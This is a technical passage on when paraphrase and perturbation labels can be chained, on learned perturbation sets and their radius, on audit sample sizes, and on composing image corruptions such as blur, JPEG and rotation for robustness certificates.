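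### Asking people about two-step pairs

Test scores show only indirectly whether chaining works. Abujabal, Saha Roy and colleagues (2018) asked people directly for *ComQA*, while sorting questions from the website WikiAnswers into groups with the same meaning. The site's users had already grouped the questions, but loosely. One group of ten questions combined who Henry VII's sons were, who his second son was and when his oldest son died.

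Five workers judged whether each pair of questions were paraphrases, and the majority decided. To save effort, Abujabal and colleagues merged groups that shared a question, which assumes that paraphrase is transitive. They checked this assumption on 1,100 random pairs (q1, q3) for which workers had accepted both q1–q2 and q2–q3. Workers accepted 93.5% of these pairs.

About 6.5% of two-step chains failed, give or take 1.5 points. Some of that is ordinary error, since workers also disagreed with the researchers' own labels on 3.4% of 600 pairs. The test was also easy, because the questions were factual and had short, definite answers. If every further step failed at the same rate, about 76% of five-step chains would still hold. The rate may change from step to step, so a builder who allows longer chains should test them at that length.

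### Exact and approximate sameness

Chen and colleagues are right that paraphrase labels can be chained if paraphrase means having exactly the same truth conditions. Let x ~ y mean that x and y are true in exactly the same situations, and suppose that x ~ y and y ~ z. In any situation where x is true, y is true, and so z is true. By the same argument in reverse, x is true wherever z is. So x ~ z. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) gives a version of this proof.

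The proof assumes that each sentence keeps one reading throughout, so it does not cover the clinic example, where the reading of "late" changed.

The first half of the proof also shows that one-way entailment is transitive. If every step in a chain only drops information, the first sentence entails the last, however long the chain is. The single-step rule for labels that record whether a text establishes some fact therefore also holds for the whole chain.

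Quora's standard is loose enough that its duplicate labels may not be chainable. The relation is transitive if two questions count as duplicates only when they have exactly the same good answers, but not if it is enough that some answer serves both. For example, a long answer about exercise could serve both "How can you increase your height?" and "Can skipping increase my height?", and a long answer about growth in adolescence could serve both the general question and one about a 14-year-old. Neither answer has to serve both of the specific questions, but the closure still puts all three in one cluster.

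Approximate sameness fails for a simple reason. Suppose two texts count as paraphrases when the distance d between their meanings is at most t. If x is within t of y, and y within t of z, then

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≤ 2t

and the distance can be as large as 2t. After n steps it can be nt. To guarantee that a chain of n steps ends within a distance T of the source, a builder can allow at most T/n per step.

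Many programs measure closeness by turning each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and taking the cosine of the angle between two lists. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. A threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees. Two such steps can add up to 52 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.62, and three can take the cosine down to 0.22. The first and last sentences of a short chain can therefore be far apart even when each adjacent pair meets a threshold that looks strict.

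Images have the same problem. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) observes that being a near-duplicate "is not transitive" and shows a picture of a cat turning into a dog through a series of near-duplicates. The system still uses transitive closure, but only to join groups that are already tight, and then splits the result where it has gone wrong.

A tolerance relation is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. Its groups can overlap, unlike those of an equivalence relation. When the relation is not transitive, any division into separate groups must split some related pair or put some unrelated pair together.

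The name "tolerance" also connects to the heap paradox. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a vague word has tolerance if, when it applies to one thing, it applies equally to another that is only slightly different. *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via Reverse Mathematics* (2025) states the principle for points that are "sufficiently close".

Classifiers have a similar problem, because having the same label is transitive, unlike being a near-paraphrase. If a classifier gives A and B the same label, and B and C the same label, then A and C also have the same label. So a classifier that gives the same label to both members of every accepted pair also gives a single label to each cluster of the closure, even if nobody added the chained pairs to its training data. If the accepted pairs connect the carrot question to the honey question, any classifier that satisfies all of them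 must give those two questions the same label.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

Most builders now use a language model to decide which texts mean the same, so it matters whether the model's labels can be chained. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) found that BERT-era models broke transitivity less often than symmetry, but more training data reduced only the symmetry violations. So passing a symmetry test is not evidence that a model's labels can be chained.

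More recent work has tested related abilities. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the small model Mistral-7B was no better than chance at inferring equality along chains, with accuracies of 0.53, 0.51 and 0.50 over two, three and four links. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that models handled short chains of relations between meanings reasonably well but generally failed on long ones.

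*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examined LLM judges' preferences between summaries. For 33% to 50% of the documents, depending on the judge, there was at least one cycle in which the judge preferred summary A to B, B to C and C to A. The cycles were concentrated in a small share of documents, typically those whose summaries differed only subtly in quality. Paraphrase chains also consist of small differences, although preference is a different relation from sameness of meaning.

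None of these studies measures how often a model that accepts A–B and B–C as equivalent rejects A–C. Liu's error rates allow an estimate. Liu asked six models whether sentences listing a man's hobbies, in various orders, meant the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 87% of the equivalent pairs and 7% of the others. If its errors are independent, then for three sentences that all mean the same, the chance that it accepts exactly two of the three pairs is

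3 × 0.87² × 0.13 ≈ 0.30

Wrongly accepted pairs do more damage, because a single one between two groups is enough for the closure to merge them. Two groups of ten sentences have 100 possible pairs between them, so a merger is almost certain at an error rate of 7%, and the chance is still 63% at 1%. Current models should make fewer errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but larger groups have more pairs that could be wrongly accepted.

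The same problem arises when programs decide which database records refer to the same person or thing. That relation is transitive, so any failure comes from errors in the matching. In *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), taking the transitive closure of the matches raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 on a dataset where the matcher's precision was very high. On two others it reduced F1 from 0.540 to 0.000 and from 0.667 to 0.002, because common field values chained unrelated records into huge clusters. The paper's rule of thumb is that closure is safe when precision is above 0.9 and very harmful when it is below 0.5. For paraphrase, high precision is necessary but not sufficient, because meaning can drift along a chain even if every label in it is right.

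Current systems differ in how they group texts from pairwise paraphrase labels. *VISTA* (2026) uses a language model to check entailment in both directions, but it prompts the model to ignore differences in "detail level". It then takes the full closure, joining everything connected by a chain of matches. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) does the same, though it acknowledges that a model's similarity verdicts may not be transitive. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), the model compares each new answer only with one representative of each existing group. This still assumes transitivity within a group, but if every member is within distance t of the representative, no two members are more than 2t apart. The full closure has no such limit. Liu's method groups texts by how densely they are linked, so a single false link has little effect.

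Conflicts can also help find bad links. *TransClean* (2025) runs a record-matching model on the pairs that the model's own matches imply, and uses disagreements to look for false matches. For the Quora list, this would mean rechecking the links between the carrot and honey questions before changing that pair's label.

A builder who wants to chain paraphrase labels can test them as Abujabal and colleagues did. For each chain length, people should judge a random sample of end pairs without seeing the texts in between, and the builder should keep only lengths with an acceptable failure rate. The sample should include pairs from the largest clusters, where one bad link creates the most wrong labels. If an end pair fails, someone should read the whole chain to see whether one label was wrong or the meaning drifted gradually. The builder can correct a wrong label, but fixing drift requires a shorter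 chain or a stricter standard for each step.

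## Choosing the generator's starting input and the size of the set

Even with sound training pairs, a builder has to choose the generator's starting input and the latent radius. Wong and Kolter compared three kinds of starting input for corrupted photographs and proposed a rule for choosing the radius. Both choices depend on how the generator learns from its pairs.

### Training on pairs

Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that learns to describe the difference between two related inputs with a list of numbers, the code z. It consists of three neural networks:

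- The encoder takes the source x and its altered version x̃. For each number in the code it returns a mean and a spread, which describe a bell curve of suitable values.
- The prior takes only x, and also returns a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each number. Its bell curves describe the codes to expect before anyone knows how x will change.
- The decoder takes x and a code and returns a picture, g(z, x). This is the generator that defines the perturbation set.

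Take a clean photograph of a bus and a foggy version of it. The encoder turns the pair into bell curves, the training program draws a code from them, and the decoder rebuilds the foggy picture from the clean one and the code. The program then adjusts all three networks to increase

average of log p(x̃ | z, x) − KL(encoder ‖ prior)

The log term equals a constant minus half the squared distance between the rebuilt picture and the real foggy one, so it is higher when the rebuilding is more accurate. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from the prior's, and is zero when they coincide. Without this penalty, the code could store the whole foggy picture and the decoder could ignore the clean one. Because storing information in the code raises the penalty, training pushes the code to hold only what the clean picture does not supply, such as where the fog is thickest.

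After training, the perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε}

where ‖u‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line length of u. The prior therefore shifts and stretches the ball of allowed codes. If the prior gives one number in the code a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.5, then u = 2 produces the value 4. With a spread of 4, the same u produces 11. The radius counts in units of the prior's spread, so the same ε can allow small changes to one picture and large changes to another.

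The centre of the ball, u = 0, gives a typical alteration of x rather than x itself. If a clean photograph is paired only with corrupted images in training, there may be no allowed code that returns it unchanged.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Wong and Kolter prove that, if training goes well, the set contains a close approximation of each real alteration. Suppose the average squared rebuilding error over the encoder's codes is e, and a ball holds 90% of those codes by probability. Then at least one code in the ball has an error of at most e/0.9, about 11% more than the average, because if every code in the ball had a larger error, the average would be above e.

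That ball is centred on the encoder's mean, while the perturbation set is centred on the prior's. The proof shows that the good code lies within

ε = B·r + √(K₁ + K₂ + …)

of the prior's centre. Here r is the radius of the 90% ball, Kᵢ limits the KL divergence for the i-th number in the code, and B is a stretching factor that approaches 1 as the Kᵢ approach zero. The smaller the KL divergence, the smaller the radius needed to include the real alteration.

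The guarantee also holds for bad pairs. If annotators wrongly accept a question about when people marry as a paraphrase of one about why they marry, successful training puts the wrong question in the set.

Their other theorem concerns likelihood. If we draw codes from the prior and discard those beyond the radius r, the average squared distance between the generated picture and the real alteration is at most

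e·H/(1 − α)

where α is the share of probability outside the ball (0.1 in the example above), and H grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ. Real alterations are therefore reasonably likely, which makes random members useful as extra training data. The bound is much looser than the one on the best member. Wong and Kolter regard part of this gap as desirable, because a set whose average member closely resembled one foggy picture would have little room for blur.

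Neither theorem limits the worst member. Wong and Kolter show why with a function that has a narrow spike:

δₐ(z) = a − a³|z| if |z| < 1/a², and 0 otherwise

Suppose the code z is a single number and δₐ(z) is the error of the picture it produces. The spike has height a and a base of width 2/a², so its area is 1/a. The standard normal density is never above 0.4, so the average error is below 0.4/a. With a = 100, the average error is below 0.004, but the error at z = 0 is 100. As a grows, the average error falls towards zero while the worst error grows without limit. Shrinking the radius does not reduce the worst error because the spike is at the centre.

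Real generators are unlikely to be this extreme. A limit on how quickly the output can change with the code would rule out such steep spikes, but the theorems do not provide one. In practice, the over-approximation error measures the problem. It is the largest squared distance between any member of S(x) and the real alteration x̃.

Wong and Kolter trained two generators to imitate pixel noise on handwritten digits. The best members of the two sets were about equally close to the real alterations, with errors of 0.25 and 0.27, but the over-approximation errors, which measure the worst members, were 0.65 and 0.35. So generators that do about equally well on what the theorem covers can differ by almost a factor of two in over-approximation error.

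A high over-approximation error is not always a fault. If a threat model allows a digit to tilt by 45 degrees in either direction, the set should include both a digit tilted fully left and one tilted fully right, even though they are far apart. The measure helps find members that a person should look at, but it cannot show whether they still have the right label.

### Clean or corrupted starting images

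Wong and Kolter trained three versions of their CIFAR-10 corruption generator. One always started from the clean photograph, another used random pairs that could include both clean and corrupted pictures, and the third used only corrupted pictures.

| Measure | Clean start | Mixed | Corrupted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 28 | 34 | 28 |
| KL divergence | 69.31 | 160.60 | 182.85 |
| Error of the encoder's code | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
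| Error of the best member found by search | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Average error of random members | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Over-approximation error | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.00057 | 0.00083 | 0.00085 |

The encoder's code is the encoder's mean, moved to the edge of the ball if it lies outside. The program searches from that code for a closer match. Reconstruction error uses codes drawn from the encoder, with no limit on their radius.

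Wong and Kolter recommend the clean start whenever a clean version exists, and the recommendation is sound. They also conclude that the clean start is substantially better on every measure, but it ties with the corrupted-only start on radius and over-approximation error, and the search finds almost equally good members in both sets. The search result for the clean start is slightly worse than the code the search began from, so differences of 0.001 probably mean little.

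The starting inputs differ most clearly in the KL divergence, which measures how much information the code has to carry. It is about 100 bits for the clean start, 232 for the mix and 264 for corrupted pictures only. A clean photograph contains the detail needed to make each corrupted version. If the generator has to turn a heavily blurred picture of a bus into a foggy one, the code must supply the detail that the blur erased. The codes also lie closer to the centre with a clean start, at a median distance of 3.9 compared with 10.8 for corrupted pictures only.

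The mix has the largest radius. Wong and Kolter suggest this is because the generator has to produce the clean image as well as the corrupted ones. The set around a foggy bus must then include the sharp bus, and the radius must be large enough to cover the most distant pair of clean and corrupted images. They did not test this explanation separately. Each generator also has its own latent space, so the radii of 34 and 28 are not strictly comparable, but the mix's higher over-approximation error also suggests that its set is larger.

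A mixed set also treats a directional relation as if it ran both ways. There is no reason to include fog removal in a threat model of weather and camera faults. Starting only from clean inputs preserves the direction, but the generator then gets no training on corrupted inputs, which matters when a system feeds the generator's output back into it.

Most recent learned sets for images start from the clean picture. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reuses this kind of autoencoder on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 to prove properties of classifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark in which the generator takes an unaltered digit and produces slanted versions of it, and a prior network sets the centre of the ball.

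*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) uses less information about the source picture, learning a distribution of perturbations that either ignores the picture or depends only on its label. With ten labels, the label-dependent version formed only six distinct clusters, so some classes shared similar perturbations. Neither version can adapt to an individual picture, such as one in which the object is small and easy to hide.

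### Starting inputs for text

Wong and Kolter's lighting data is the closest parallel to paraphrase, because none of a scene's 25 photographs is the unaltered one. They trained on random pairs from each scene, treating every photograph as an equally good starting point. That is reasonable for lighting, since all the photographs show the same objects. It is less clearly reasonable for a group of paraphrases, because each sentence may have been compared only with the original and not with the others.

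Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, use a benchmark with 100 user queries, each with ten paraphrases that people have checked. One such group offers three sets of training pairs, assuming that people checked each paraphrase against the original:

| Starting input | Ordered pairs | Pairs based on a direct comparison | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original only | 10 | 10 | Nothing about the reverse direction |
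| Either member of each checked pair | 20 | 20 | The relation is symmetric |
| Any member of the group | 110 | 20 | The relation is symmetric and transitive |

Starting from any member adds 90 pairs of paraphrases that nobody has compared, each linked through the original sentence. If these pairs fail at the 6.5% rate that Abujabal and colleagues found for two-step pairs, about six of the 90 would be wrong.

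Starting from the original works well when the threat model has a definite source, such as a test question or an official instruction, and it allows one-way pairs. Training in both orders suits pairs that pass the entailment test in both directions. Starting from any member requires either a strict standard of sameness or a direct check of every pair in the group.

No sentence is privileged as the starting input if a paraphraser has the same probabilities of producing each rewording whether it starts from a sentence x or from any paraphrase of x that it generates. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, call such a paraphraser distributionally closed. Rewording twice with it gives the same distribution as rewording once.

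This is much stronger than symmetry. In the earlier example, the paraphraser produced the sentences with "commenced", "started" and "began" with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 when given "commenced", but 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20 when given "started". The total variation distance between these distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.49. It would be 0 for a closed paraphraser.

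Xin and colleagues need this condition for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The rate can change if a user rewords the questions the system receives but not those used to calibrate it. When the paraphraser is within ε of closed on average and the method uses m rewordings per question, the rate changes by at most mε. With ten rewordings, this bound guarantees a change of at most five percentage points only if ε is at most 0.005. Averaged over the rewordings of "commenced", the example paraphraser has an ε of about 0.25, so the bound is useless with four or more rewordings.

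Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphraser may not be closed. Their observed rates still generally stayed near the target, so a failure of closure need not cause much harm on average. But because closure can fail, a builder cannot treat the choice of starting sentence as arbitrary without testing it.

Several recent systems start from the original. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewords texts, for example by translating them into another language and back. A more distant language causes more drift, so the choice of language gives rough control over the size of the change.

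Fu and Barez add a learned change to a language model's internal representation of the original query, rather than generating text, and treat the result as a paraphrase. They make the change as large as possible while keeping the model's loss on the reference answer within a fixed amount of its original value. This avoids choosing a radius, but a small change in loss doesn't show that the meaning is preserved. If the model is insensitive to a difference that matters, such as whether a question about side effects includes "may", the loss may hardly change and the altered query will be accepted as a paraphrase.

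They also found that, for Llama-2-13b-chat, the paraphrase with the worst response tended to be further from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. The distance had a correlation of 0.36 with the drop in quality. This gives some support for measuring distance from the original, but the comparison may partly reflect style, because GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and they may resemble each other in style more than any of them resembles the original.

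### The largest-distance rule for the radius

To choose the radius, Wong and Kolter use pairs held out from training. For each pair they measure how far the encoder's mean code lies from the prior's mean, in units of the prior's spread, and take the largest distance:

ε = max over pairs of ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖₂

Here μ(x, x̃) is the encoder's mean code for the pair. The rule puts the code of every held-out pair inside the ball, but it can also admit changes that are not in the data. Wong and Kolter accept this because, for adversarial attacks, they consider a set that is too large generally better than one that is too small. A set that is too small leaves out real changes, so a classifier may look robust when it is not.

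Because the rule takes a maximum, one unusual pair, even a mislabelled one, can determine the radius for every input. In the clean-start set, three quarters of the codes lay within 10.2 of the centre, but the radius was 28. The rule also does not guarantee that the set will cover new data. For the generator trained only on corrupted pictures, the largest distance on test data was 29.57, outside its radius of 28.

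The radius also determines which kinds of corruption the set contains. At a radius of 5, the clean-start set includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion. A builder who chooses a smaller radius to avoid extreme members may therefore remove fog from the threat model altogether, and should say so.

The lighting set shows the opposite risk. Wong and Kolter observe that at the set's full radius of 17, an attack begins to cast dark shadows that obscure objects in the scene. The task was to identify the material at each point in the picture, such as fabric or plastic. If a shadow completely hides a surface, no classifier can identify its material from the picture alone.

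### Sets that cross a class boundary

Preferring a larger set is safe only if the extra members keep the source's label. If they don't, as in the clinic chain, the set contains inputs with different correct labels, and a classifier that gives them all one label must be wrong on at least one, however it is trained.

Two sets can also conflict without either containing the other's source. Take two pictures that differ in a single pixel, with values 100 and 112, and suppose that this difference changes the correct label. With a budget of 8, both sets include the pictures in which that pixel has a value from 104 to 108. A classifier that gives one label throughout each set must therefore give both sources the same label.

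The same can happen with text. "The clinic is open late" could be in the sets around both "The clinic is open until eight" and "The clinic is open until midnight". If only the second clinic offers night care, no classifier can classify both sources correctly and be robust on both sets.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse this problem for sets defined by a distance. Each input has a smallest change that alters its correct label. A radius beyond that point forces errors, and a smaller one may leave out larger changes that are harmless. Avoiding both problems would require a distance that places every input with the same label closer than any input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, since anyone who had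 it could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

They then tested the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. They altered digits within a fixed limit to resemble other digits, and asked 40 people to label them. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations succeeded, as did 88% of those that one of the researchers made by hand.

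One classifier was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test digits under any change within this budget. On the 100 automatic alterations, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the new labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the budget allowed changes that altered a picture's correct label.

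Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this fault, because the test data contains few pictures that lie between classes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a classifier can fit its training data with an excessive radius only if no two training inputs with different labels lie within that radius of each other. Checking for such pairs takes little compute, but a radius can pass the check and still be too large. In the pixel example, the two pictures pass because they are 12 apart and the budget is 8, yet their sets conflict.

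These experiments concern pixel balls, and a learned set may avoid many bad directions because its changes come from real examples. Wong and Kolter judged the adversarial pictures from their corruption set reasonable by inspecting examples themselves, without a human study.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure a change to a picture by how far it moves the picture towards other classes, instead of by its overall size. They use training data to find the directions that lead to other classes, separately for each picture. Noise, blur and compression can then count as small even when they change many pixels considerably. A builder could use this measure to remove dangerous changes from a learned set without shrinking the set in every direction. Because the measure depends on the training pictures, it may miss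 a change that alters the label if the resulting picture resembles none of them.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes a similar comparison for text. It measures how far a sentence's embedding moves under a list of edits that preserve the sentence's meaning and a list of edits that change it, such as negations and altered quantities. If the largest distance in the first list is smaller than the smallest distance in the second, a radius between the two separates the lists.

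There may often be no radius that separates rewordings from edits that change the meaning. For example, rewording "The drug may cause drowsiness" as "This medicine can make you sleepy" could move the embedding much further than deleting "may". Any radius that includes the rewording then also includes the deletion, so the builder needs a different distance or an additional meaning check.

The same comparison works for a latent radius. A builder can start with the largest-distance rule, have people mark members at various distances as acceptable or not, and look for a gap. If there is none, the builder must either leave out some real alterations or add a separate filter for members that change the label.

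### Auditing the members by hand

If a fraction p of a set's members have the wrong label, the chance of finding no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, use this formula for document searches that may miss relevant items, and give the sample sizes it requires:

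| Failure rate to rule out | Samples, one set | Samples per set, ten sets at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 2% | 149 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,058 |

These figures assume that every sample passes. One failure in 299 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. A set with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of passing an audit of 299 samples, so a builder who wants to show that the rate is below 1% needs a set with a failure rate well below 0.5%, or a larger sample.

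The last column applies to a builder who wants to test ten radii and then choose one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also describe a method for a fixed sequence of tests that needs fewer samples. Adapted to radii, the builder tests the smallest first, increases the radius until one fails, and keeps the last that passed. Each test can use the 299 samples for a single set, because a bad radius can be approved only if the first bad one in the sequence passes by luck. The builder must fix the order and the target rate before seeing any results.

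A practical audit could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the generator, the radius and the rule for judging a failure. If the audit leads to a change in any of them, draw new samples, because the old ones cannot certify a set that they helped to design.

2. Choose sources at random from the inputs the system will serve, and draw one member for each. Taking 100 members from each of three sources would reveal a lot about those three sources and very little about the rest.

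3. Sample at several distances from the centre, including the full radius, and apply the formula to each distance separately. A code in the CIFAR-10 generator has about 500 numbers, so random draws from the prior nearly all lie about √500 ≈ 22 from the centre. They would almost never test the edge at 28.

4. Have people label each member without seeing its source, and then compare it with the source. Mix in unaltered inputs, as Tramèr and colleagues did, to measure ordinary disagreement. For text, also include known changes of meaning, such as a deleted "may". If the judges catch only 80% of these, a limit of 1% on the failures they find becomes a limit of 1.25% on actual failures.

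5. Search for the worst member of each set. Useful searches look for the member furthest from the source, the one that most increases the classifier's loss, and the one closest to an input with a different label. A search over two differently labelled sources can also look for a member that their sets share. Repeat each search from several starting codes and show the results to the judges.

6. Ask people to construct bad members themselves. On MNIST, handmade changes altered the label more than twice as often as automatic ones at the same budget. For text, a person can write a rewording that changes the label and check whether the generator can produce it within the radius.

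*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) proves that an auditor can check the result after every sample and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough, provided there have been no failures. After t successes, the success rate is at least 0.05^(1/t) at 95% confidence. A single failure reduces this bound to zero, so an auditor who expects a few failures should fix the sample size in advance and use the ordinary formula.

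Random samples and searches support different claims. In the spike example with a = 100, a random code has about a 1 in 12,500 chance of hitting the spike, so 299 samples would miss it almost 98% of the time. The 1% limit would still be correct, because fewer than 1% of codes are bad. If a search finds no bad member for 59 randomly chosen sources, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of sources have a bad member that this search would find. A better search may still find one, so a builder should report the search method and the number of attempts along with the result.

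## Applying an image corruption more than once

The audits above test pictures that a generator makes in one pass, but a photograph may go through several corruptions before a classifier receives it. Someone might take it in fog with a lens slightly out of focus, save it as a JPEG and send it through an app that compresses it again. A threat model that limits each corruption separately may therefore allow much more damage in total than any one corruption could cause within its limit.

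Composition means applying one change to the result of another. Let φ(x, α) be the image x after a corruption with setting α, such as the width of a blur. A second pass with setting β gives φ(φ(x, α), β). For some corruptions, a single pass with some other setting gives the same image as the two passes, so one number can describe the whole chain.

### Resolvable transformations

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, call a transformation resolvable if every first setting α has a function γ_α such that

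φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β))

for every picture x and every second setting β. The function uses only the settings, so the same rule holds for all pictures. It must also be smooth and must give different results for different values of β. If γ_α(β) = α + β, the transformation is additive.

**Gaussian blur** is additive. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. The setting that adds is the variance of the curve, which is the square of its standard deviation. For a blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels followed by one of 4,

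3² + 4² = 9 + 16 = 25 = 5²

so a single blur of 5 gives the same picture. We can think of a blur as scattering the light from each pixel by random distances. Two independent scatterings add their variances, as independent random quantities always do.

A variance cannot be negative, so more Gaussian blur cannot reduce the total variance from 5 to 3. The relation therefore holds in only one direction, which also affects the choice of random noise for a certificate.

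The rule that variances add is exact for continuous images, but on a pixel grid it depends on the blur's weights. Many programs set these weights by sampling the Gaussian curve at whole-pixel positions. Along one row, two of these blurs with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels leave the centre pixel with 64% of the weight, whereas a single blur with the combined variance leaves it with 56%. The difference is negligible for blurs with standard deviations of 3 and 4 pixels. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023) describes weights for pixel grids that obey the rule exactly.

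**Brightness and contrast** together are resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues add a constant b to each pixel and then multiply by a positive factor. Suppose we add 10 and then double, and do this twice:

2 × (2 × (x + 10) + 10) = 4x + 60 = 4 × (x + 15)

Two passes that each add 10 and then double the result are equivalent to one pass that adds 15 and then multiplies by 4. The constants combine to 15, not 20, because the second 10 is added after the first doubling and so counts for half as much.

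These settings can be negative, so a later pass can undo an earlier one, but only if no pixel reaches its minimum or maximum value.

**Translation** shifts the picture sideways or up and down. Li and colleagues say it is additive if the software fills the gap at the edge with mirrored pixels, but not if it fills the gap with black. Even with mirroring, translation is additive only if the software keeps the original picture. For example, shifting a row with values 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 two pixels to the right gives 30, 20, 10, 20, 30. Shifting this result two pixels back gives 10, 20, 30, 20, 10, because the first shift removed the 40 and 50. Translation is exactly additive if pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one.

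**Rotation** is not resolvable. Most pixel positions in a rotated image fall between old ones, so the software averages the nearest old pixels (interpolation). Rotating by 15 degrees twice averages the pixels twice, while rotating by 30 degrees averages them once, so the pictures differ slightly. Moving a row of pixels by half a pixel also averages them. The row 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 becomes 0, 50, 50, 0 after one half-pixel move and 25, 50, 25 after two, but a single move of one whole pixel leaves the 100 intact.

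Li and colleagues call rotation and scaling differentially resolvable, meaning that a resolvable transformation can take us from any rotated version of a picture to any other. The simplest is adding the difference in pixel values, which always works. The definition is useful because a small change of angle changes the pixels only slightly, so we can test a classifier at closely spaced angles and calculate how far a picture at any angle in between can be from the nearest tested picture.

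Some corruptions have no effect the second time. Pixelating a picture twice with the same blocks of two pixels gives the same result as pixelating it once. If the second pixelation uses a different block size, the result may match no single pixelation. For example, pixelating the row 60, 0, 0, 120, 0, 0 in blocks of two and then in blocks of three gives 40, 40, 40, 20, 20, 20, while blocks of three alone give 20, 20, 20, 40, 40, 40.

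Repeating JPEG compression at the same quality changes an image little after the first pass. JPEG splits the picture into small blocks, represents each as a mixture of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 40, and a second pass leaves it at 40 apart from small errors in converting to and from pixels. If the second pass uses a step of 7, the 40 becomes 42, whereas a single pass with a step of 7 would have turned 37 into 35. Recompressing at another quality can therefore do more damage than either compression alone.

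### Chains that exceed the limit

The family of all Gaussian blurs is transitive, since applying one Gaussian blur after another gives a Gaussian blur. A threat model needs a limit, however, and a limit breaks transitivity. If the limit is a standard deviation of 5, two blurs of 4 are each allowed, but together they make a blur of √32 ≈ 5.7, which exceeds the limit. The transitive closure of the limited relation contains every amount of blur, including blurs so wide that the picture is almost a single colour.

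*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition, requiring the combined setting to lie in the same set of settings as the two it came from. Gaussian blur meets the condition if any width is allowed, but not if the set stops at 5. When a corruption is described as "resolvable", it therefore helps to check whether the word applies to the whole family or to the limited set.

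Chains of paraphrases also exceed their limits, but for blur we can calculate the excess. After n blurs of width s, the total width is s√n, so four blurs of width 2.5 reach a limit of 5 exactly. Uniform fog follows a similar rule. Two equally bright layers of thickness 0.5 each halve the contrast, so together they leave a quarter of it and have a combined thickness of 0.75. No such formula exists for paraphrases, such as replacing "in the evening" with "late" and then "late" with "late at night".

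The same arithmetic applies when the received input is already blurred. If the limit around the source is 5 and the camera has already added a blur of 3, the remaining allowance is √(25 − 9) = 4. Allowing another blur of 5 on the received input would bring the total to as much as √(9 + 25) ≈ 5.8. The camera's blur must be estimated, since the source is usually unavailable.

Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees stays within a 30-degree limit, but interpolating twice gives an image that no single rotation produces. A set containing only single rotations of the original omits this image, so a certificate for that set doesn't cover it. The set would include the image if it also allowed a small change to each pixel.

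### Why later processing cannot restore lost information

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory. If someone processes a picture without any other information about its subject, the result cannot contain more information about the correct label than the picture did. In symbols, if y is the label, x the picture and z the processed picture, then

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can preserve information or lose it.

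On average, the best possible classifier for sharp pictures does at least as well as the best one for blurred pictures, because anyone with a sharp picture can blur it and use the classifier for blurred pictures. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove this for two labels.

The blur described earlier turns one-pixel stripes and plain grey into the same picture. If half the pictures show striped fabric and half show plain plastic, a classifier can be right every time before the blur, but no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy after it. Sharpening software may draw stripes back in, but it has to do so for both materials or neither.

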